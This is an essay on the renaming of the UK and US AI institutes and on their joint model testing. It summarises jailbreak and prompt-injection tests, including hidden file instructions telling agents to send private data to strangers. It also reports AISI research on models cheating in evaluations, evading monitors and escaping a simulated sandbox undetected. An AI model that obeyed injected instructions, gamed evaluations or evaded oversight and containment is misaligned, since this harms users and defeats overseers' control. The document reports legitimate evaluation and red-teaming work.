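The philosopher W. B. Gallie had a theory of why some arguments about words never end. Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, imagines a championship in a game like skittles, with no scoring and no judges. One team specializes in speed, another in direction. Each team's supporters call it "the champions", and they mean it, because they think it plays the game best. Argument can win over a few neutral spectators, but it can't settle the matter. Gallie thought that art, democracy and social justice work in much the same way, and gave seven conditions for such a concept. "AI safety" meets most of them:

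- The word praises an achievement. "Safe" plainly does.
- The achievement has several parts. AI safety has at least four.
- People can reasonably rank the parts differently. Birtwistle gives bias a higher place than Kyle does.
- Its standards can change with circumstances in ways that nobody can predict. New models keep bringing new dangers.
- Each side knows that others contest its use, and has some grasp of their reasons. Harding and Kirk-Giannini certainly do.
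- All sides look back to an exemplar, an original whose authority they accept. This is doubtful.
- Their competition plausibly helps to sustain or improve the achievement. This is uncertain.

Gallie's requirement of a common exemplar is the hardest condition to satisfy. Safety engineers look to their own risk assessment methods, and *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) argues that some uses of "safety" in AI may directly contradict theirs. Researchers who worry about catastrophe have other founding texts. Gallie warns that without a common exemplar, a word may be "radically confused", a single label for two or more concepts that nobody would need to fight over once they were separated. Kyle treated "safety" as such a label, assigning the gravest risks to the institute, bias to one program, and the safe adoption of AI by business to another.

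Gallie's theory explains the British argument better than the American one. Birtwistle and Kyle disagreed about which harms a public body should examine first, and both could give reasons. Cruz wasn't offering a truer account of AI safety. In Gallie's skittles example, he would be closer to someone who wants the alley closed. Gallie foresaw that competition over a word might do too much harm, for instance by producing "savage political cleavages" among the supporters, and he saw no justification for continuing the contest in that case.

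Yet the same looseness had helped the institutes at the start. Gallie notes that a contested concept is ambiguous, because listeners may accept it with a different description in mind, and persistently vague, because one proper use doesn't reliably predict the next. He was explaining why people quarrel, but both features also make a joint statement easier to sign. If one government wants tests for bioweapons, another wants protection from bias and a third wants reliable products, all three can endorse "AI safety", as ten governments did in San Francisco. None of them has to give anything up until a minister must say what the institute will and won't study.

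A vague word can attract opponents as well as supporters. Suppose a fifth of a legislature strongly objects to each of the four jobs that "safety" covers, with no overlap between the groups. Each job would have the support or tolerance of 80 percent, but 80 percent would also object to something the word covers. Vagueness therefore changes from an advantage to a handicap when people start judging a term by what they dislike in it rather than what they like, as Republicans did with "safety" after 2024. "Security" is vague enough to face the same risk.

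### Did "security" turn AI into an emergency?

Barry Buzan, Ole Waever and Jaap de Wilde argued in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998) that calling something a security threat is an act as well as a description. In *Securitization Theory*, Baele and Thomson explain that a leader first tells an audience that an issue threatens the survival of something they value, such as the state. If the audience accepts this, the leader can take measures that ordinary politics would not allow. The attempt may fail, and Buzan, Waever and de Wilde generally prefer that it does, because success leaves less room for debate. The reverse, returning an issue to normal political bargaining, is called desecuritization.

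Kyle's announcement fits the first step reasonably well. At a security conference, he spoke of people who would use AI against "our institutions, democratic values, and way of life". But he asked for no extraordinary measures. Testing remained voluntary, and the new crime team was an ordinary administrative change. In the same speech, he rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists" and presented controlling risk as a condition for economic growth. By the standard of the 1998 book, this is at most half of a securitizing move.

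*AI Safety vs. AI Security* suggests the gravity of existential threats helped make "AI safety" so prominent in international discussion. When Kyle adopted the word "security", he kept a warning about loss of control but listed it alongside fraud and cyberattacks, which are serious but familiar crimes.

Baele and Thomson explain that later scholars look less at speeches and more at practices, including the creation of specialist institutions. Britain moved further by that measure, since its testers now had closer links with the interior ministry and the defense laboratory. Although such links might be expected to increase secrecy, the UK institute had already withheld its biology results in 2024, when it was still a "safety" institute. Khlaaf worried that governments would examine their own use of AI too lightly, which is also an unusual concern for this theory. Its usual concern is that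 the word "security" will give governments too much power over a threat.

Lutnick's statement is harder to classify because he presents American AI as an ordinary industry again but foreign AI as more of a threat. His complaint that national security has been used as a pretext looks like desecuritization, but the search for backdoors in adversaries' systems does not.

### Did the work change with the word?

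Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that the boundaries of a field affect who works with whom, which researchers count as experts and whose concerns reach policymakers. Carvao similarly writes that "language is never neutral." If this is true of the institutes, their research topics should have shifted after the renamings. The table compares what each institute published, funded or asked its research partners to do.

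| Work | Before the first renaming | After it |
|---|---|---|
| UK: misuse | Tests of cyber and biology abilities and of safeguards | The same, plus crime; grants for preventing misuse and protecting critical industries |
| UK: alignment and control | Early tests planned on deception and self-copying | Tests of self-copying skills; grants for oversight and control |
| UK: society | Grant applications invited on societal risks; bias among the planned test areas | Research on human influence, flattery by models, overreliance and jobs; no known program on bias |
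| US: misuse | Tests of cyber and biology abilities; guidance on misuse of powerful models | Draft guidance on measuring uplift |
| US: alignment and control | Tests of AI development | Practices for handling incidents in training and evaluation |
| US: society | Consortium work on fairness and on labeling AI-generated content | Consortium asked in March 2025 to reduce "ideological bias" |

The British institute's work changed less than its new name suggests. The first grant fund under that name offered researchers anywhere in the world up to £200,000 each, according to the UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*. It covered the protection of critical industries, the prevention of misuse, and human oversight and control of highly capable systems. Oversight and control are close to what researchers call alignment, the effort to make AI systems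 do what people intend. The grants therefore still covered catastrophe prevention. Research on AI's effects on society also continued, but shifted from discrimination to influence, dependence and jobs.

The US and UK bodies' mission statements barely differ, though one was written under the name "safety" and the other under "security". In 2024 the US center, then still a safety institute, said it existed to advance "the understanding and mitigation of risks of advanced AI", in a document that Harding and Kirk-Giannini quote. By mid-2026 the AI Security Institute in London described its mission as giving governments "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI" and developing mitigations.

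In the US, the misuse guidance that Cruz attacked in 2024 has a loose successor in the uplift draft, which the center is circulating under its third name. Fairness and content labeling are no longer on the American list of topics. That list is short, though, and shows little about how much effort the center puts into any of them.

The comparison has several limits. Publications and grant calls don't show how many people worked on a subject, what it cost, or what either body kept secret. One British grant fund and one earlier invitation are too few to calculate a trend from. Work on a paper published in spring 2026 may have begun under the old name, and some topics would have grown anyway as models improved. In Britain, the effect of the new name can't be separated from the effect of the order to exclude bias, because Kyle made both changes on the same day.

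In the United States, the work and the name changed separately. NIST removed fairness from the consortium's work in March 2025, three months before the center's name lost the word "safety". In the fall of 2026 the center changed its name again but kept the same list of tasks. This suggests that officials' instructions mattered more than the label. A name could still have a slower effect on which researchers apply for jobs and grants. A specialist in discrimination might not think of writing to a "security" institute, and comparing applications from before and after 2025 would show whether such people had stopped applying.

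## Did joint testing survive the renamings?

The UK institute and the US center kept testing AI models together after their names diverged, most recently in July 2026. But the Americans joined neither of the Network's two exercises in 2025, the first of which happened before either body changed its name.

| First published | Joint work | Who took part | The US center's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Second Network exercise, on safeguards in ten languages | Nine of the ten members | None |
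| July 2025 | Third Network exercise, on AI agents | The same nine | None, but the testers used its software |
| September 2025 | Tests of products and safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic | UK and US | Full |
| February and July 2026 | Written guidance on evaluation | The Network | A member, though its share of the writing is unclear |
| July 2026 | Cyber test of a Chinese model, Kimi K3 | UK and US | Full |

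### Two exercises without the Americans

Slides by Korea AISI, the South Korean institute, list the United States, Britain, Singapore and Japan as the leaders of the Network's joint tests in November 2024. Only Britain, Singapore and Japan led the second exercise, which the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2025) presented in Paris on February 11 and 12, 2025. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) lists six more participants: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) lists the same nine. The United States, which had been the Network's first chair, was the only member that did not take part.

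Neither government seems to have explained the American absence. The subject of the tests is an unlikely reason, because the American team had been the only one to run the multilingual benchmark in the first exercise. The change of administration is more plausible. Trump had taken office three weeks before the results came out, and none of the center's staff went to Paris. But the teams may have divided up the work in December or early January, when the Biden administration was about to leave office and nobody could promise that American staff would be available in the new year. The renamings can't have been the reason, because neither had happened yet.

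The nine teams tested whether a model that refuses harmful requests in English also refuses them in other languages. They started with 699 English prompts about privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, nonviolent crime and jailbreaks, and translated all or some of them into nine languages. Singapore's team gave the prompts to two openly available models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. A third model graded each answer as acceptable or not, and people who spoke the language graded it again. Where the two grades differed, the human grade counted.

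On average, 85.1 percent of one model's answers and 73.7 percent of the other's were acceptable. Vij and colleagues don't reveal which model got which score. Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, and weakest against jailbreaks. The automatic grader was less reliable than the teams wanted, disagreeing with the human graders on 18.9 percent of the Japanese answers and 15 percent of the Telugu ones, most often because an answer opened with a warning and then gave the harmful help.

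Some of the difficulties came from outside the software, such as differences in national law. One prompt concerned the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Canadian graders, who judged the Cantonese answers by Canadian law, pointed out that Eliot's copyright had expired in Canada at the start of 2016, so the model had no copyright reason to refuse. Two institutes can use the same prompt, model and settings and still run different tests if their graders apply different laws.

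The third exercise, published in July 2025, was the Network's largest and tested AI agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists the same nine members, again without the United States. Singapore led the half on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which used about 1,500 tasks and 1,200 simulated tools in nine languages, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. Some tasks were plainly malicious. Others were harmless but required the agent to read a file containing a hidden instruction, for example to send private data to a stranger. An agent passed if it refused the malicious tasks and ignored the hidden instructions, and failed if it refused a harmless task.

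A larger, closed model passed about 46 percent of the time and a smaller, open one about 23 percent. In the second exercise, the best combination of model and subject had reached about 99 percent, though the tasks and models differ too much for a strict comparison. A pass could also be misleading. The Canadian team found that models sometimes resisted hidden instructions better in Farsi than in English, apparently because they used their tools too poorly in Farsi to carry out the harmful request. The team expected the models to become less safe in Farsi as they improved.

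The UK institute led the other half, on cyberattacks. British and Australian testers and the EU's AI Office ran two open models through two public sets of hacking challenges, with ten attempts at each challenge, and then changed one setting at a time:

- They doubled the limit on how much text an agent could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). This produced almost no extra successes.
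- They added instructions to reason more carefully, which made no significant difference. In the first exercise, similar instructions had helped to open a nine-point gap on the reading test.
- They took away individual tools, again with no significant effect.
- They raised the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. One model got clearly worse and the other hardly changed.

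The settings that matter evidently depend on the test and the model, so institutes can't agree on them once and for all and have to keep comparing results. This is a reason for the matching benefit to last. Seah and colleagues also seem to have mixed up two model labels. In the detailed analysis, Model E gets worse at high temperatures, with average scores down about 39 percent on one benchmark, but in the closing list of findings it is Model F.

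The US center did not take part in this exercise, but the cyber teams used agents and a version of Cybench that it had posted online. Cybench, one of the exercise's two sets of challenges, has 40 challenges, the same number as the public set that the Americans used to test Claude and o1 in 2024. It is probably the benchmark that they had rebuilt to run on agents based on Inspect, the British software. If so, the Americans had built on a British tool, and the British, Europeans and Australians were now using the result.

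Washington had not left the Network, either. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2025) lists the United States among the countries represented when the Network's directors met in Vancouver that July. The Americans came to the meeting and stayed out of the tests. (Kenya did the reverse.)

### At OpenAI and Anthropic

During the same months, American and British testers both worked with two American companies. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), published on September 12, describes two separate tests. The US center, then known as CAISI, looked for security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. It found two, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. The UK institute tested the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses,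 and OpenAI responded by changing its products and retraining some of its filters.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), published the same day, describes something closer to joint testing. Both institutes attacked early versions of the filters that Anthropic uses to block jailbreaks, on models that included Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before their release. They found several kinds of weakness. Anthropic fixed most of them individually but redesigned part of the system to deal with one.

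Neither company gives scores or mentions a shared plan or a comparison of results. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) describes the American work as done "in partnership with" the UK institute and refers readers to the companies for details. As in 2024, it is safer to call the testing "parallel" than "joint".

In 2024 the institutes gave a model a set of tasks, scored it and wrote a report. In 2025 they instead spent months looking for flaws, told the company what they found, and tested again after the repairs. OpenAI argues that this can be more useful than a single test before release, and it probably is for making products safer. It is less useful for comparing the institutes' methods, because a list of repaired flaws can't show whether an American and a British tester would have graded the same model alike. The public also learned of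 the work mainly from the companies whose products had the flaws, which had an incentive to emphasize the repairs.

### A promise caught up in a trade dispute

Six days after those posts, during Trump's state visit to Britain, the two governments signed the Technology Prosperity Deal, a political agreement that included the institutes' partnership. The clause on the institutes comes last in the list of AI projects in the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America*. It gives them "a shared mission to promote secure AI innovation" and lists three kinds of work: best practices in standards and metrology (the science of measurement), a better understanding of the most advanced models, and staff exchanges.

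The White House's *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025) claims that the deal "strengthens and refocuses" the partnership. "Refocuses" is easier to defend than "strengthens". The 2024 memorandum included at least one joint test, while the new clause mentions none but is firmer about exchanging staff. When NIST repeated the clause almost word for word a week later, it left out the staff exchanges.

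The deal created no legal obligations and was to take effect only alongside "substantive progress" on a separate trade agreement. In December 2025 the United States suspended the deal, including its promise about measuring AI. The British side blamed American demands for concessions on trade issues outside the technology partnership, according to the Washington Examiner's *US pauses ‘historic’ technology agreement with UK over trade concerns* (2025). Free Malaysia Today's *UK looks to restart cooperation after US suspends tech deal* (2025) reported growing American frustration with British rules on food and industrial goods.

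Kirkwood (2026), in *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions*, describes the deal as only partly revived in late October. Talks had restarted in February, but the two sides remained stuck on Britain's digital services tax and online safety rules.

The suspension is useful evidence because it had nothing to do with AI testing. If the institutes' work depended on their leaders' goodwill, a public falling-out should have interrupted it. The falling-out doesn't seem to have ended the work, since the institutes published a joint test in July 2026 while the deal was still unsettled. The 2024 memorandum presumably still applied, because the deal expressly left existing agreements alone. But no joint test by the two has surfaced from the ten months between September 2025 and July 2026, and an outsider can't tell whether they had paused or were working in private.

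### What the Network wrote down

The Network had met in San Diego in early December 2025, shortly before the suspension. The meeting produced technical goals more than a method for reaching them. According to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*, members agreed to strengthen their joint work on evaluation, to make their methods more rigorous and comparable and to keep pace with new models.

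The specifics came in 2026. In February the Network published a list of key practices and open questions, which NIST posted too. In July, to coincide with a meeting in Seoul, it completed its first guidance document. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) outlines what the document covers:

- defining what an evaluation is for, and choosing benchmarks to fit
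- making results comparable, both in the settings used to generate a model's answers and in the criteria for scoring them
- adjusting prompts and tools in rounds until the test measures what the model can really do
- running the tests, keeping logs and finding bugs

The middle two items cover what had made the teams' scores differ in the first exercise, which the Americans had helped to run. The guidance also builds on NIST's publication on evaluation, AI 800-2, so the United States had more influence on the Network's written methods than its absence from the later tests suggests.

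Members left harder questions open, and individual institutes offered answers in essays. Singapore's institute discussed how to test a whole product rather than the model inside it. Canada's recommended publishing as much as possible about an evaluation while withholding details that could help an attacker or leak into training data. France's advised evaluators with little time or money to ask first what decision the results would affect, and to begin with quick tests. The Network plans to address agents next, an area where the third exercise showed that much remains unsettled. The guidance does not guarantee matching scores, because two institutes could follow all of it and still use different tasks, as the British and Americans did in 2024.

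### The American tests of Chinese models

The US center did much of its most visible work alone. On September 30, 2025, it published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that they lagged behind American models in performance, cost, security and adoption. The center compared them with four American models on 19 benchmarks, according to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*, and found that they repeated inaccurate Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often. The White House had requested this kind of test in its action plan that July. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) quotes Lutnick calling reliance on DeepSeek's models "dangerous and shortsighted".

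A cabinet secretary's enthusiasm for a result is a reason to check how the testers got it. The center's next DeepSeek evaluation, published in May 2026, used fairly sound methods. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Its staff committed to the benchmarks in advance, so they could not pick the ones that made DeepSeek look bad. They also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that they were running the model properly.

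To combine the results, the staff borrowed a method from school testing. They assumed that each model has an ability and each task a difficulty, and that the probability of success depends only on the gap between them, with a 50% chance when the two are equal. They then found the values that best fitted all the scores. Each 200 points on the resulting scale roughly triples a model's odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, against 999 for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 1,260 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The center concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier, while DeepSeek's own figures implied about two months.

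The center also found that V4 Pro cost less to run than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, a result that someone promoting American AI would have had no reason to invent.

The Americans stayed closer to British methods than the purpose of these tests would suggest. They ran the agent tests with an agent built into Inspect, the UK institute's evaluation framework. They also warned that their scores on one public software benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in instructions, agent software and token budgets. The Network's exercises had studied much the same differences.

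In July 2026 both institutes evaluated GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and published separately. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) judged its cyber abilities similar to those of Opus 4.6. The UK institute ran its own set of 70 narrow cyber tests and also found Opus 4.6 the closest match, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). In late 2024 the two institutes' cyber tasks had given conflicting results on whether Claude had improved. The 2026 agreement is weak evidence that the two sets of tests have come to measure the same thing, since it covers only one model and the UK institute may have seen CAISI's result first.

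The institutes still described the results differently. The UK institute compared open models with closed ones and put the gap at four to seven months, while the US institute compared Chinese models with American ones. The leading open models were Chinese and the leading closed ones American, so both institutes could use nearly the same data.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and planned to make its weights public by July 27. The two institutes tested the model and published a joint report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), before the weights were public. They probably could not have done this in eleven days without already sharing many routines.

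They used ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University benchmark of how well models turn software flaws into working attacks. ThreatCluster's *Scmp Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed* reported that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent, against 76.2 percent for the top American models. Kimi K3 did not get its own code running on the target in any of the 41 tasks, while the American models did so in 20. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported that Kimi K3 did beat GLM-5.2, and that its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

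The institutes also tested Kimi K3 on a simulated company network with deliberate weaknesses, where an attacker has to complete 32 steps. TechInformed reports that the model completed all 32 in one of ten attempts. The UK institute was already using this network in its own tests, so the US institute put its name to results from a British test.

The joint assessment of a Chinese model is the best single piece of evidence that joint testing survived. In 2024 the institutes had published two sets of scores from two sets of tasks, whereas this time they published one assessment under both names. But a Chinese model is the easiest case for joint testing, because both governments wanted to know what it could do, no American company had to agree, and neither side was giving away anything of its own. The test would have gone ahead whether the institutes valued matching each other or just happened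 to share a concern at the time.

### The reported order to stop publishing

About a month before the Kimi K3 test, the Trump administration reportedly told the US center to stop publishing reports on what leading AI models can do. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) attributes this to *The Wall Street Journal*, which cited several people familiar with the matter.

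The center then published two such reports in July, on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. Officials may have withdrawn the instruction or never applied it strictly. More likely it concerned only American models, since the action plan had favored publishing results on Chinese ones. Even so, both July reports included some results for American models as a comparison.

By the time of the 2025 renamings, the two institutes were doing little joint testing of unreleased American models. They don't appear to have published side-by-side scores for one since o1 in December 2024.

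An end to publication may not hurt British and American testers very much if they can still exchange results in private, which is how the teams in the first exercise explained the gap in their math scores. The other members of the Network would lose more. The cyber teams in the third exercise could use the American version of Cybench with no Americans present because the center had put it online. If two governments keep a method to themselves, nobody else can use it or check a score against it.

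Publication also exposes mistakes. Any reader can notice that two documents give different British scores for o1, or attribute the same finding about temperature to different models. Fewer people see a private exchange, and most of them have a working relationship to protect.

Secrecy would also hide departures from a coordinated practice, which Stein saw as open. If neither side publishes, one could change its tasks or hold back its most worrying results, and the other might not find out for a long time. The matching problem would then look more like arms control, and neither the 2024 memorandum nor the 2025 clause is known to provide a way to check for cheating.

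Still, there are reasonable grounds for withholding test results. A detailed report on biology or hacking can help the wrong people, and published tasks leak into training data. The UK institute withheld its biology results even in 2024, when relations were easier. The Canadian essay for the Seoul meeting also accepts some withholding, but it still calls for evaluators to explain what a test was for and how they ran it, which a ban on capability reports would rule out.

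### What grew, held and shrank

Joint testing survived the renamings, and the shared methods expanded. At the start of 2025 the partners shared a procedure and some software. By the summer of 2026 the Network had written guidance, the US center was using British software to run agent tests, and the two institutes had jointly issued one set of results from the same tasks. The payoff model predicted only that they would keep what they already had. However, politicians had shown little interest in technical details such as temperature settings, so the methods faced little pressure.

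The two institutes kept testing together, but less often. They completed three joint exercises in the last months of 2024, and the only ones known from the nearly two years since are the work at OpenAI and Anthropic and the Kimi K3 test. American participation in the Network's own exercises fell to nothing, while the Network grew from three teams to nine. The payoff model assumed that a partner's withdrawal would waste the others' preparation. That was wrong for a network of ten members, because the remaining nine could divide up the work and continue. It is uncertain how long they will, since no fourth Network exercise has appeared.

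The American institute now publishes less, except about Chinese models, while the British institute has kept publishing. In the same month as the Kimi K3 report, the AI Security Institute published a study of how frontier models cheat during its evaluations and another on weaknesses in the monitoring systems that AI companies use internally. The payoff model made no prediction about publication. Of the three, publication is where the two institutes have moved furthest apart.

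## What did the 2026 dispute over early access to models show?

Each government could decide what to publish, but not which unreleased models it had access to, because most of the leading ones belonged to American companies. In 2026 the White House also began to influence who saw them and when. That September, British testers lost early access to at least one important model. They appear to have regained it within weeks, but nobody has fully explained why they lost it or got it back.

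### Washington goes first

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2, 2026. It gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Agencies also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the US government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners". The government and the developers would choose those partners together.

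The order doesn't define a trusted partner. It links early access to the security of critical infrastructure, which suggests banks, utilities and software companies more than foreign governments. It mentions neither allies nor the US center. The Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency were to lead the work, and they only had to consult NIST, the center's parent agency. Most of the officials arranging early access were therefore not the ones who had tested models with the British.

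Trump also ruled out using this part of the order to create a mandatory license for new models, but within two weeks the administration used another of its powers. In mid-June it placed an export control order on Anthropic, which then pulled its two most advanced models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 (Gold, CNN, *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*). The Commerce Department feared that users could get around the models' safeguards. After about a fortnight it let Anthropic supply some "trusted" American firms (Reuters, 2026, *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks*). It fully cleared the models after a cyber review (Ticong, 2026, *White House Clears Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 After Cyber Review*), and both were back on July 1. By then Anthropic had given Fable 5 a new filter that blocked the jailbreak that had prompted the controls more than 99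 percent of the time (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*).

While those controls were in force, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI agreed. By mid-July the administration was dictating which companies could use both developers' new models, according to Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (2026). An official quoted in Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control* replied that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies".

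The official was formally right. But a request from the White House carried more weight after June than it would have before, because Anthropic had just lost its two best models for more than two weeks and both companies knew the government could do it again.

Officials finished the testing framework in early August. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes it as a voluntary set of cybersecurity assessments, and TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026) reported that it covered only closed models, which their developers tightly control. The White House still hadn't published it on September 10, according to CBS News. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office for cybersecurity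 policy, later refused to release key documents about the framework, despite an agreement it had made in September with the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project after a freedom-of-information lawsuit. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the framework gives allied governments early access to models.

### The models the British did and didn't see

The UK institute had tested the first model in the Mythos family, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. When Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on September 1, it supplied the model only to American organizations. This was the first time the company had bypassed the UK institute before a release, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026). The UK institute did test OpenAI's Astra model, which launched the same week.

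The British government's public response was mild. The Cabinet Office said the institute "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic". Others in Britain were more worried. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported fears that Washington would become the only reviewer of frontier AI. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) described concern about a "protectionist" trend among American developers.

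On September 24 Politico reported that the cyber director's office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the UK institute until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) relays the report and adds that a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg the next day. A senior American official told Politico that the aim was to secure US systems before partners received the models. The official also gave another reason, "Because they're American companies", and said this had been the policy with every new frontier model. The UK institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Anthropic's model.

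On October 11 the *Telegraph* reported that the administration had reversed its decision. American developers could again give the institute early access, according to a Reuters story on the report, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). The table shows what is known about the main models before, during and after the dispute.

| Model | Launch in 2026 | What the UK institute received |
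|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April | Access for a cyber evaluation |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 1 | No access before launch |
| OpenAI's Astra | September 3 | Access in the week of the launch |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 22 | Reportedly no early access; Anthropic did not confirm |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | September 22 | Reportedly no early access; OpenAI did not confirm |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | November | Access to a pre-release version |

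The dispute is usually dated from September 24 to October 11, a span of 17 days, but those are the dates of two newspaper reports. If Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 because of the White House's request, the restriction had lasted at least 40 days when the *Telegraph* reported its end. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) presents the request as the cause but dates it to September, and Anthropic had launched the model on September 1. The company may have received the request earlier, or may have withheld the model on its own initiative after what happened in June.

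The September 22 launches are also puzzling. Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that American officials wanted to review those models before international partners received them. But the companies had already launched them by the time of the Politico report. A hold on the UK institute's access to a public model matters only until launch day, when British testers can use it like everyone else. Mythos 5.1 was different because Anthropic never offered it to the public, so its launch did not give British testers access.

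### Did the British use their restored access?

The institutes did test models before release, working with the company that had bypassed them in September. On December 2 the UK institute (AISI) published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which draws on its pre-deployment testing. The accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), explains that staff had been tracking models in pre-deployment testing since May to find out how easily a monitoring system could catch them misbehaving.

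The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) covered the findings in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). It reported that the British institute tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards turned off, and set it to escape from a simulated sandbox, a sealed environment that limits what a model can reach. In the least protected sandbox, 45 percent of the escapes it attempted succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. The institute identified the newest model in the study only by a code name, DERWENT, and did not disclose whose it was.

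This was much better access than a member of the public gets. A tester who has only the released version of a model may learn more about its safeguards than about the model underneath. Anthropic announced Mythos 5.2 in November, so the British test was probably in October or early November, after the reversal. The test date, the number of days the institute had, and whether American testers had finished first are not public.

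### Two governments with the same argument

The American security argument is a serious one. A model that is good at finding software flaws can help whoever gets it first to repair or exploit them. Trump's June order also set up a clearinghouse to coordinate finding such flaws and distributing patches, so American officials had a practical use for a few weeks' head start. Each additional organization that holds a powerful model is also another place someone might steal it from. Butcher reports that Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK institute, said in October that even the developers could not stop an adversarial country from stealing their models.

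The UK institute also acknowledged, in its December publication, that an AI system had failed to behave as intended during one of the institute's tests. A cautious American official could reasonably count this as a drawback of sharing, though it doesn't show that the British were careless, since the American companies reported similar incidents.

The argument doesn't explain why British testers had to wait. A few weeks of patching in Washington would be just as useful if a team in London was examining the same model at the same time, as both institutes had done in 2024. Anthropic also gave Mythos 5.1 to American organizations outside the government. If the danger came from the number of people with access, adding the testing institute of a close intelligence ally would hardly have been the largest risk. The official's other reason, that the companies were American, is a claim about who has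 the right to decide and is unrelated to patching.

The policy was also newer than the official made it sound. In late June, Axios described the request about GPT-5.6 as the first of its kind. The UK institute then tested Astra in the week of its launch, even though OpenAI rated that model's cyber abilities "critical", the kind of danger the policy was supposed to address. Astra may have gone through an American review first. If so, the policy was consistent and Anthropic's behavior needs another explanation.

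The British objection is strongest where it repeats the American argument. Britain also has banks, hospitals and government networks that it wants to repair before attackers have the tools to break in. The concern was not confined to Washington. Jones recounts that the first Mythos model had prompted crisis meetings among finance ministers and central bankers earlier in the year. A British government that has to wait for America's review must also take the result on trust, because the framework was secret and the administration had reportedly told the US center to stop publishing on what leading models can do.

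The objection is weaker where it suggests that Britain was entitled to early access. Britain had relied on voluntary arrangements, which companies could end. British officials seem to have understood this, since they made no public demand for access.

### A line or a closed door?

The payoff model used for the other layers of the partnership fits access badly, because a head start is valuable only if somebody else doesn't have it. Two institutes can share a method without either losing it, but if both test a model in the same week, neither has a head start.

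Suppose a developer can deal with only one outside team at a time. If both governments insist on going first, the developer loses patience and launches without them, and each government gets a payoff of 0. If the American team goes first, the United States gets 3 and Britain gets 2. If the British team goes first, Britain gets 3 and the United States gets 2.

| | Britain accepts second place | Britain insists on first place |
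|---|---|---|
| US insists on first place | US 3, Britain 2 | 0, 0 |
| US accepts second place | 0, 0 | US 2, Britain 3 |

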